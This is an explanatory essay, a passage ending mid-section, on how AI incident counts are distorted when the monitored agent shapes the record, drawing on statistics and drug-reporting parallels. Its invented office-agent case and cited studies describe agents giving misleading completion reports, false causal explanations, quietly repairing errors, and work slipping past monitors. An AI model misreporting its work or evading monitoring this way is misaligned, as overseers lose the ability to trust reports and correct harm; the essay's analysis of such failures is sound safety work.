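# Selection effects in AI incident data when the monitored system influences the record

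## How an event becomes an incident record

An AI incident record describes occasions when an AI system caused harm or broke a rule. Companies keep records on their own products, regulators receive some reports by law, and a few organisations compile public databases, mainly from news coverage. People use incident counts to judge safety, much as they use crash counts for cars and side-effect reports for medicines.

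Suppose a company releases a new version of its AI system, and the number of recorded incidents falls by half over the next three months. The system may have become safer, but the count would also fall if customers used it less, or if just as much went wrong and people noticed less of it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often use leads to harm. Only the last of these, the rate of harm per use, measures safety. Reduced detection is hard to rule out when the system itself writes much of the documentation.

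### Terms and setting

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or broke a rule the system should have followed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Published definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an incident only if harm followed, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from contributors' submissions, also accepts "near harm".

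Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in sessions, users or miles. It is the denominator of the incident rate, so twenty incidents in a thousand sessions is a rate a thousand times higher than twenty in a million.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, emphasizes that an agent has tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents. A transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and results. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call it an activity log and say it should also cover the filters and other software around the model. A monitor is a program,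 often itself an AI model, that reads transcripts or actions and flags some for attention. Some monitors screen messages as they pass, and others review stored logs afterwards.

Incident records concern systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation". This definition does not exclude use inside the developer's own company, which can carry more risk than a public product. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal systems face fewer restrictions and may have powers that customers never get, such as launching training runs. Internal use also involves no outside customers who could complain about problems.

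In testing before release, testers choose the tasks, know how many they ran, and can check each result, so they can notice failures far more easily than in real use and calculate how often they occur. But tests lack the variety of real use. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which suggests they may behave differently in tests.

### Noticing the deletion

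In an invented case, a clerk at an insurance broker asks an AI office agent to delete the file of Maria Jansen, who has closed her account. The broker has files on two people with that name. The agent deletes the file of the one who is still a customer, which the office's rules forbid, and reports: "Task complete. The closed account has been removed."

Mengesha and colleagues describe an event's path to a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture, and fit with the database's scope. An event passes the first filter only if someone or something notices it.

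The clerk is the most likely person to do so, and the clerk reads the agent's summary. A summary can mislead without any intent to deceive. The agent did delete a file, and no error message appeared. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading reports in real programming sessions. Of 435 sampled reports by coding agents, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. One agent submitted a fix and then reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it described the previous version because the fix was not yet running. An unsupported claim is not necessarily an incident, so the 37% does not measure how often agents cause harm. It does suggest that the reports are a poor guide for a supervisor who reads nothing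 else.

Omissions in an agent's reports matter as much as errors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, put 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks to AI readers. Readers with the full record of the work scored 92.7%, while readers with only the agents' accumulated reports scored 52.0%. The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly. The information was therefore available on request, but a clerk who suspects nothing does not ask which Maria Jansen the agent picked. Many of the questions concerned details a supervisor doesn't need, but the gap between the two groups of readers was still about 36 points on questions that two separate models both judged relevant to supervision. The size of the gap may not carry over to office work, which may differ from programming, and the tasks were not randomly sampled.

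The agent can also raise the problem itself. If it had asked which customer the clerk meant, there would have been no incident. If it had mentioned afterwards that two customers share the name, the clerk would probably have checked. Anthropic found that its coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but cautions that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments". Whether an agent discloses a problem also depends heavily on circumstances. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes experiments on nine deployed systems in which one step was always left unfinished. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers withdrew a needed tool and assigned that step to another system.

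The supplier of the office software may run a monitor over the transcripts. The monitor relies partly on the agent's own written reasoning, and "the customer closed the account in March, so the file can go" makes the deletion look justified. Unless the monitor can check the customer list, it has little other evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the total. Incidents that both people and monitors missed are not included in that total.

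Finally, the agent may repair the damage before anyone notices. Later in the same run, it finds invoices that no longer link to a customer and restores Jansen's file from last night's backup. The clerk never sees that the file was missing. But that morning's notes are lost, and whatever led the agent to confuse the two customers hasn't been fixed. A conscientious employee would also try to repair the damage, but would perhaps tell someone about it.

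### From the office to a database

If the agent did not repair anything, the loss comes to light when Jansen telephones two weeks later and the clerk cannot find the file. In the attribution stage, someone then has to recognise the loss as an AI failure. The obvious place to look is the filing system's access log, but it shows a deletion by the clerk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems often log an agent's action on a user's behalf in the same form as the user's own. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) similarly notes that when agents work with a person's credentials, their actions look like that person's in every later log.

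The clerk may then ask the agent what happened, and the agent may suggest a synchronisation fault. If the clerk accepts that explanation, the loss is recorded as an ordinary software error. Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims by coding agents and found that 12.4% were faulty technical explanations, which gave causes that nobody had established or wrong rules about how a tool behaves. The sample includes only cases in which a user challenged the agent's report and the agent conceded the point, so it omits claims that nobody challenged. This is a selection effect, in which recorded events differ from all events because some kinds are more likely to be recorded.

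Attribution is even harder when the agent and the affected service belong to different companies. The affected company can see the harmful actions but not the account behind them, while the AI vendor has the account's logs but no efficient way to find the right session. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a real autonomous attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack originated in an evaluation at OpenAI, but the two companies established this only when their separate investigations connected.

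At the recording stage, a record has to be created and then survive. An agent's own log is a weak basis for one, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows why with a small proof that compares two histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no rule that reads only the log can tell the histories apart. A mail gateway that independently records every message would have a record of the third email. By default, agents' actions have no such independent record. In Jansen's case, the filing system could provide one if it distinguished the agent from the clerk.

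Whether evidence of an event survives depends on how long companies keep transcripts. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. It had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. There are good privacy reasons for short retention, but this kind of rule first discards the transcripts in which nobody noticed anything wrong. If Jansen had called in the sixth week, the supplier might have had nothing left to examine.

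People decide whether to disclose an event. The office manager may find a lost file too trivial or too embarrassing to report. The supplier may investigate and keep the result to itself; Ezell and colleagues think developers have poor incentives to share such findings. Legal reporting duties cover only grave cases, such as "serious" harm to property under the European Union's AI Act. The agent can indirectly influence the manager's decision, because the manager may rely on its account of how much was lost and why.

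Next, the people or programs that compile a database have to find the report and include it. The agent has no direct influence on this. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) observes that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. No newspaper will write about the deletion of Maria Jansen's file. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) does list a more dramatic deletion, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

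The report must also fit the database's scope. Kumar and colleagues admit only events with a retrievable source and a quotation that establishes what happened, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. Whether an event is in scope can also depend on what the agent did after the mistake. Under the OECD's definition, the loss of Jansen's file could count as harm to property. If the agent restored the file in full, the same mistake would be at most a "hazard", the OECD's word for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database could still accept it as near harm.

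Detection probability is the chance that an incident ends up in a given record. It covers every stage, not just detection. An incident must pass detection, attribution and recording to enter a company's internal file, but it must pass all six filters to enter a public database, and the losses compound. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, fewer than two in a hundred would enter the database.

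### Why incidents go missing

The clerk might notice the missing file and keep quiet, out of haste or fear of blame. Hospitals and airlines have long experience of this kind of under-reporting by people. It makes every count too low, but a fall in incidents per session is still informative if clerks report problems with the new version as readily as they did with the old one. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare trends rather than totals, since a stable bias cancels out.

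An event can also go unrecorded because the monitoring doesn't cover it, without anyone choosing to withhold a report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found such gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code and missed calls to subagents, which handle parts of a task for another agent. Such gaps do limited damage to comparisons as long as the share of work they leave out, and the risks of that work, stay the same.

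Recording is system-dependent when the detection probability varies with the behaviour of the system under observation. One could test for this by swapping one version of the agent for another while keeping the event, the staff and the instruments the same. If the wrongful deletion then becomes more or less likely to reach the record, the recording depends on the system.

In a hypothetical example, the old version of the office agent deletes ten wrong files in three months, and the clerks catch eight because its summaries name every file. The new version does the same amount of work and deletes twelve wrong files, but its summaries are shorter, which users like, and the clerks catch only four. Recorded incidents have fallen by half while actual incidents have risen by a fifth. A company that relied on the count could also withdraw the better product, because a version that deletes five wrong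 files and reports all five looks worse than one that deletes ten and reports three.

In practice the causes overlap. Clerks who have read a year of confident summaries may stop checking, so the agent's writing style changes how much people report. An agent that starts passing more of its work to subagents moves that work into the kind of monitoring gap METR found, even though nobody has changed the monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators test for this by checking whether agents can cause their own traffic to bypass monitoring.

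## What statistics can infer from incomplete incident counts

On average, the number of incidents in a record is the product of three quantities:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × detection probability

The expected number of recorded incidents is N × r × s, where N is exposure, r is the true incident rate and s is the detection probability. A company usually knows N, because its servers count sessions. Dividing the recorded count by N estimates r × s, but the count alone cannot show how large each factor is. Fifty recorded incidents in a million sessions could mean that 50 happened and people noticed them all, or that 5,000 happened and people noticed one in a hundred. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) accept that public AI incident databases have the same limit and cannot measure risk without further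 data on how common the systems are and how often people report incidents.

Collecting more incident counts of the same kind does not help separate how often incidents happen from how often they are recorded. Statisticians usually model rare events with a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady rate. If each event has a fixed probability of being recorded, the recorded count also follows a Poisson distribution, and its mean is the true mean multiplied by that probability. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) credits Moreno and Giron with pointing out in 1998 that any two combinations of true mean and recording probability with the same product predict exactly the same data. Following the count over time does not separate them either. In *A marginal moment matching approach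 for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020), disease models with different reporting probabilities fitted the same series practically equally well.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that an analyst who discards duplicate reports of city problems, such as fallen trees, cannot separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them. The first report establishes that a tree is down, and the pace of later reports about the same tree shows how readily people in that area report. Problems in downtown Manhattan drew reports at three times the rate of problems in Queens, so a map of raw reports would make Queens look in better repair than it is. This method needs repeat reports, and an AI incident such as a deleted customer file may never draw a second one.

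Another way to split the product is to find a variable that affects only one of its factors. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes this as one of the conditions under which a common regression model can separate the two. For example, an office with two clerks might catch more of an agent's mistakes than an office with one, even though the agent does the same work in both. But the analyst has to know in advance that staffing affects only detection. According to *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), fitting the model does not show which factor a variable belongs to. The variable of most interest here, the version of the AI system, can affect both factors, because a new version may make different mistakes and also describe them differently.

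### A falling record with rising harm

Suppose a company replaces version A of its agent with version B, and usage stays the same.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 200 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 10% |
| Incidents recorded | 50 | 20 |

The record falls by 60% while harm doubles, and a standard significance test would not reveal the problem. If both versions had the same recorded rate, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would come up by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The test correctly shows that luck is an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show whether the change is in r or in s. With ten times as many sessions, the company would be even more confident and still wrong about which version is safer.

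*CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, reports results for two agents that attempted the same 361 tasks. The weaker agent solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it left 71 tasks unsolved. In a record built from the agents' own admissions, failures would drop from 142 to zero, while unsolved tasks fell from 248 to 71. The record would correctly indicate improvement, but it would also suggest that nothing went wrong any more. The agents were two very different models rather than successive versions of one product, and an unsolved task is not necessarily an incident.

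### Wald's missing aircraft

Statisticians can sometimes reconstruct events that a record leaves out. The best-known example comes from Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the popular story, Wald advised the American military to armour its bombers' engines, because planes hit there had not come back. The military had wanted to armour the parts with the most bullet holes on the bombers that returned. Its mistake was survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group from the members that remain visible.

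Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found little evidence for the best parts of the story. Wald's memoranda are technical and contain no advice on what the military should do. W. Allen Wallis, who had been in Wald's group, later gave the story some support, recalling that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. The memoranda are reprinted in Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

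In Wald's first example, 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Wald assumes that every lost plane fell to enemy fire and that each hit leaves a plane flying with the same probability, q, however many hits it has already taken. The 32 planes that returned with one hit are then a fraction q of all the planes that took one hit, so 32/q planes must have taken one. By the same reasoning 20/q² planes took two hits, and so on. The total number of planes hit must be 80, because 320 of the 400 came back untouched. This gives an equation with one unknown:

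32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had a 14.9% chance of bringing a plane down. Wald could also work out that, of the 20 missing planes, about 12 fell at the first hit, 5 at the second and the rest later.

A second example compares parts of the plane. The engines make up 27% of the surface but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes, which implies that a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time. For the fuselage, the figure is 5%. Wald shows that data from returning planes alone cannot yield these numbers. If a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in one of them, the other area may never have been hit, or every hit there may have been fatal. The surviving planes would look the same in both cases. Wald therefore used outside knowledge of where bullets land, from the known spread of the guns or from test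 firing with dummy bullets.

An AI incident record lacks the most important information Wald had, a count of the missing cases. Lost planes could be counted because they were absent from a list of 400, but a session with an unnoticed incident ends normally and the company files it with the successes. If the airfield had likewise logged the 20 lost planes as landing undamaged, it would have recorded 340 undamaged planes and 60 damaged ones. The right-hand side of the equation would then be 60 and the solution would be q = 1, which would mean that hits never bring down a plane.

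The outside knowledge is also less reliable. The kinds of mistakes an agent makes depend on its version, so last year's test results may not describe this year's errors, whereas the spread of German gunfire did not depend on the design of the American plane. Assuming a constant q is less of a problem, because Wald showed how to relax that assumption. In another example, he assumed only that each hit cut the chance of surviving the next one to between 80% and 90% of its previous value, which gave a range of 84.4% to 97.4% for the probability of surviving a first hit.

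### What the gaps depend on

Whether an analyst can correct for missing data depends on why the data are missing. Suppose a company learns whether a session contained an incident only if someone reviews the session. The data are missing completely at random if the chance of review doesn't depend on anything about the session, as when a reviewer opens a random 1% of sessions. Multiplying the number of incidents found by 100 then estimates the total.

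*A Novel Test of Missing Completely at Random* (2023) defines data as missing at random if the chance of observing them depends only on what the analyst has observed. Despite its name, this condition allows very uneven review. For example, the company might review one in ten of the sessions in which the agent deleted a file and one in a hundred of the others. Deletions would then be overrepresented among the reviewed sessions, but the company could correct this by counting each incident from a deletion session ten times and each incident from any other session a hundred times.

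Data are missing not at random if the chance of review depends on whether an incident occurred, even among sessions that look alike in everything the company knows. This is usually true of ordinary incident reports. For example, the clerk looks for Maria Jansen's file because she telephones about it, and people don't telephone about files that are still there.

Incident counts can sometimes be corrected even when the monitored system influences which incidents are recorded. Suppose a company reviews a random one in five sessions where the agent's closing summary mentions a problem, and one in fifty where it reports success. The agent's wording affects which sessions people review, but the company has every summary and knows each session's probability of review, so it can weight the results to correct for this. Weighting cannot correct the count if sessions that report success have no chance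 of review. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, explicitly assume that complete observation has a positive probability whatever the values of the variables.

Mathur and colleagues also recommend judging whether the condition holds by examining causal paths. Roughly, data are missing at random only if no causal path still links a missing value to its absence once the analyst has accounted for the other variables. In Jansen's case, accounting for the agent's summary closes the path that runs from the deletion through the summary to the clerk, but the path through Jansen's telephone call stays open. Adding variables does not always help. In an analysis of a Stockholm health survey, Mathur and colleagues found that including income in the correction weakened the estimated effects. Tests can sometimes refute the assumption that data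 are missing at random but, as *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) points out, can never verify it.

Automatic safety monitors can depend on the same assumption. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes one that estimates an agent's rate of harm from stored outcomes, with a mathematical guarantee on its error. The guarantee holds only if the chance of storing an outcome does not depend on whether it was harmful. Suppose 2% of outcomes are harmful, and the company stores every harmless outcome but only a quarter of the harmful ones. The harm rate in the stored data is then about 0.5%, and collecting more data in the same way only narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure.

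### Bounds instead of estimates

If no credible assumption about the missing data gives a single estimate, an analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible values and report the interval between them. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied it in April 2020, when about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. With no information about the untested, anywhere from none to all of them could have been infected, so the interval was at least 99.5 percentage points wide.

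They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have had the infection than tested people, which was plausible because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had been infected. The interval for Illinois shrank to between 0.1% and 51.7%. Much of the remaining width came from the possible false negatives, because under these assumptions the upper limit could not fall below 40% even if very few people tested positive.

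The same reasoning applies to reviews of AI sessions. If reviewers examine 5,000 of a million sessions and find ten incidents, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 995,010. If the unreviewed sessions are no riskier than the reviewed ones, and the reviewers miss nothing, the upper limit is 2,000. If reviewers instead miss incidents in up to 1% of the sessions they pass as clean, the upper limit rises to about 12,000.

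Most of the narrowing of the bounds comes from assuming that unreviewed sessions are no riskier than reviewed ones. That is reasonable if complaints and alarms lead reviewers to the sessions where something went wrong. It is much less reasonable if reviewers choose sessions using the agent's summaries, because they would then see the mistakes that the summaries mention and miss the ones that the summaries misdescribe. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes using Manski's bounds on AI incident databases, where an analyst would have to defend a similar assumption about the unreported incidents.

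Limits on the detection probability, s, are often easier to set than limits on the number of incidents. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) favors limits on a test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it catches, partly because they do not implicitly assume how common the infection is. For incidents, dividing the recorded count by the highest and lowest plausible values of s gives a range for the real number. If detection for version A lies between 30% and 70%, its 50 recorded incidents imply 71 to 167 real ones. If detection for version B lies between 5% and 30%, its 20 recorded incidents imply 67 to 400. The ranges overlap, so the company cannot say which version is safer. Stronger assumptions about s could narrow the ranges but would make them less credible.

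### When the record is empty

A record with no incidents still carries some information. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons reporting complication rates of zero about a rule from the statistician James Hanley. If none of n patients has a complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

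The rule follows from a short calculation. If each of n independent sessions has probability p of an incident, the chance that none has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because a higher p would make a run without incidents too unlikely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a session has an incident with probability p and an incident is detected with probability s, the session adds an incident to the record with probability p × s. After n sessions with no recorded incident, the upper limit on p is then 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. For a million such sessions, the limit is 3 per million if detection is perfect and 30 per million if only 10% of incidents are detected. If s is unknown, there is no useful limit, because the limit rises towards 100% as s approaches zero. A company that wants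 to claim safety from an empty record therefore needs a defensible minimum for s as well as a large n.

A value of s from one setting may not hold in another. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested one general-purpose monitor in four settings. The monitor missed 2% of failures in the video game Seaquest, 19% in the video game Kangaroo, 5% in scaling computer services, and 60% in AppWorld, an environment for agents that use apps. For a million clean sessions, the upper limit would be 3.1 per million using the Seaquest miss rate and 7.5 per million using the AppWorld rate. The low miss rate in Seaquest came with many false alarms, and only 36% of the altered cases the monitor flagged there were failures. The count formula has no term for false alarms, so it applies only after someone has checked the entries.

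Estimating s from known incidents makes detection look better than it is. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents with verifiable sources and found that 19 had set off no monitoring alert. The other 17 make up 47% of the sample, but that figure overstates the share of all incidents that alerts catch, because the sample excludes incidents that nobody ever discovered.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an observer program that checked a live AI assistant for silent failures and raised no alerts in 12 days. Even if the observer detected every failure, 12 days without an alert would be compatible with failures on up to 22% of days. This figure comes from the full equation because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few days. During the same period, code audits found faults that had not yet affected users, including one that could have led the assistant to cite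 deleted notes. The paper does not report the observer's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, because precision is undefined when there are no alerts.

Some statisticians object to the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an upper limit chosen for caution can cause errors in later calculations, and that analysts should combine the data with other knowledge of the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods when comparing options. For example, a version with no recorded incidents in a million sessions has an upper limit of 3 per million, while a version with one recorded incident in as many sessions has a simple estimate of 1 per million. Comparing these two figures would wrongly favour the version with the recorded incident. Test results from before release are a sensible source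 of prior information about r, but they provide little information about s in an office where the only check is a clerk reading summaries. An empty record cannot correct a prior guess about s that is too high.

The rule also assumes that the company has defined the incident it is looking for. For kinds of failure not yet seen, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on their combined probability that tightens as testing continues. According to the paper, a limit fixed before seeing any data would have to be 100%, because many individually rare failures could together make up almost all of the probability. The method assumes that testers draw inputs at random and run the system on each. It applies to live use only if someone can recognise the failures there too.

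### Trends and stable detection

The trends that Mengesha and colleagues prefer to totals also depend on s. Dividing the recorded rate in a later period by the rate in an earlier one gives (r₂/r₁) × (s₂/s₁), which equals the change in harm only if s has stayed the same. They assume "a fixed measurement protocol", but when recording is system-dependent, s can change even under a fixed protocol.

Their main example concerns conversations in which American users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of relevant conversations tripled, so the harm rate per conversation fell by over 40%. A simulation with rough margins of error gave a 58.6% probability that use was growing while the harm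 rate fell.

The estimate relies on OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave undesired replies. If the newer models' bad replies were harder to recognise, part of the measured improvement would not be real. The simulation doesn't account for this possibility, because it draws the errors for the two years independently and centres them on the estimates.

An analyst who cannot measure s can still calculate how far it would have to fall to account for the drop in recorded incidents. Version B's recorded rate is 40% of version A's, so harm has fallen only if version B's detection probability is more than 40% of version A's, which here means above 20%. If the company could show that version B's detection probability was at least 30%, that would establish that harm had fallen. A 95% drop in recorded incidents would be much harder to attribute to reduced detection alone, because detection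 would have to fall to a twentieth of its former level.

Swedish chlamydia statistics show how a trend can mislead when what is being monitored changes but the monitoring method does not. In 2006, recorded cases in the Halland area were 25% lower than expected. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, explain that a variant of the bacterium lacked a stretch of DNA that two widely used tests targeted. The tests therefore missed it, and the drop in Halland was not a sign of progress. Once laboratories changed their methods, recorded cases nationwide rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, a rise that *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* attributes to a catch-up effect.

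### Correcting only the detected incidents

The missed infections also spread, because people with false negative results received no treatment. Treatment cured the infections that the tests detected, so the share that they missed grew. According to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, the lack of treatment gave the variant a selective advantage, and it came to account for up to 64% of cases in some areas. Herrmann and colleagues found the variant across the country, whichever tests the local laboratories used.

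When a developer improves an AI system by correcting the incidents in its record, recorded incidents can fall faster than actual incidents. Suppose that version A has 100 incidents, of which 50 are conspicuous and detected 90% of the time, and 50 are inconspicuous and detected 10% of the time. The record contains, on average, 45 + 5 = 50 incidents. The developer trains the system on these, and the next version has 10 conspicuous incidents and 45 inconspicuous ones. The number of incidents has fallen by 45%, from 100 to 55, but the expected number recorded has fallen by 73%, from 50 to 13.5. The overall detection rate has dropped from 50% to about 25%, although the monitoring is the same and the system has not learned to hide incidents.

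The result is worse if training replaces conspicuous failures with inconspicuous ones. An agent that receives credit whenever a task looks complete might stop leaving visible errors and start producing plausible but wrong results. If all 200 of version B's incidents were inconspicuous and the monitor detected 10% of them, the record would contain 20. Here too, harm could double while the number of recorded incidents fell, without any change in the monitor.

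The comparison with an infection is limited because undetected software mistakes, unlike bacteria, do not multiply by themselves. They become more common only if training or changes in use favour them. Correcting detected mistakes can also prevent undetected ones. If the office agent learns to check for customers with the same name, it will stop deleting the wrong files, even in cases nobody would have noticed. Whether a correction prevents undetected incidents depends largely on whether they have the same causes as the detected ones, which cannot be determined from a record of detected incidents.

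### When a falling count is good evidence

A falling count is good evidence of falling harm if the company can rule out the other explanations. The company has to measure how much of each kind of work the agent does, since an agent that moves from deleting files to drafting letters will have fewer chances to delete the wrong file. It also has to keep the same definition of an incident and allow time for late discoveries. *Evaluation Blindness* examined incidents in which infrastructure failures were detected within minutes to hours, while one of the other classes took months. The most recent months of a record may therefore look safe only because they are incomplete.

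A fall in detection is the hardest explanation to rule out. It is less of a concern for harms that people notice without the agent's help, such as a website going offline. For other harms, the company needs a separate estimate of s for each version, which it can get by planting known errors or comparing what independent detectors find. It can then check whether the fall in recorded incidents is larger than any plausible fall in detection.

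Keeping one detector whose findings never feed into training also helps. If its count falls along with the main record's, the improvement has probably reached incidents that the developer did not specifically correct. If only the main record's count falls, the developer may have fixed little beyond what the main monitor detects. The extra detector should use a source that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as a mail gateway's log, because two monitors that read the same misleading summaries would both show a false improvement.

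## Evidence from drug, hospital and aviation reporting

Doctors, nurses and pilots report only part of the harm they see, and researchers have measured how much goes unreported. Drugs play no part in reporting their own side effects, so the figures show how incomplete a record can be even without influence from the thing being monitored.

### How drug regulators collect reports

Spontaneous reporting relies on people to send in reports of harm. If a patient on a new antibiotic develops jaundice, for example, a doctor who suspects the drug can send the regulator or the manufacturer a form naming the drug and the reaction. In the United States, these reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is moving its database of drug reports, long known as FAERS, to a single platform for all the products it regulates.

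Reports of suspected drug reactions are useful for flagging rare ones that trials can miss. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none develops liver failure, the rule of three shows that the result is still compatible with a rate of one case per thousand patients, and millions of people may take the drug after approval. A few well-described reports can then prompt a proper study.

Reports of drug reactions in the FDA's database cannot show how often a reaction occurs among people who take the drug. The FDA explains that some reports describe events the drug did not cause, since it does not ask for proof, and that some events are entered twice, once from the patient and once from the company. Many other events are never reported. The count can therefore be too high or too low, and it also changes with publicity and with the drug's time on the market. *Characterization of Antineoplastic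 Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* points out that the database also lacks the number of people who took each drug. Notes supplied with the FDA's data files warn users not to compare drugs by their accumulated reports.

### How many reactions go unreported

The standard figure for unreported drug reactions comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for reactions in a group of patients, and the review calculated the share of those reactions that had not reached the reporting scheme. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

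Using the median as a correction factor, which would mean multiplying every count by about 17, is unsafe because the studies' results vary so widely. Sixty reports represent about 330 reactions if 82% go unreported, and 3,000 if 98% do. About half of the studies fell outside even that range. The intensive searches presumably missed some reactions too, and those are absent from both sides of the comparison.

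Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In five of the ten studies of general practice, under-reporting was 80% for serious reactions, against 95% for all reactions. In five of the eight hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious reactions, and in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, median under-reporting was 85%. A more recent review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, 4% were reported to the national scheme. The same review cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. Severity alone evidently does not determine whether anyone files a report, although the Canadian and Australian figures cover different places and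 somewhat different conditions.

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 papers and found little change since their previous review in 2009. The most common reasons for not reporting were ignorance, such as the belief that only serious reactions need reporting (86% of papers), and "lethargy", which includes lack of time (85%). In 45% of papers, professionals feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion. These are percentages of papers, so they don't show how many professionals gave each reason. The evidence on underreporting is itself incomplete, because none of the 65 papers described the professionals who didn't answer the survey.

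Several reasons for not reporting affect some reactions more than others. A doctor who reports only when certain will report an immediate rash and leave out a slow decline that could have other causes. Efforts to improve reporting can also increase some kinds of reports more than others. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) pooled five studies in which staff received a training session, a reminder card and a report form. Reports tripled. Reports of unexpected reactions rose 4.7-fold and reports on new drugs 8.7-fold, although the last figure comes from two studies and has a plausible range of 3.4 to 22. The review rates the evidence as low-certainty, and none of its studies counted false reports. Still, a hospital that ran such a session and looked only at the number of reports might mistake the increase in reporting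 for an increase in harm.

### Changes over a drug's life

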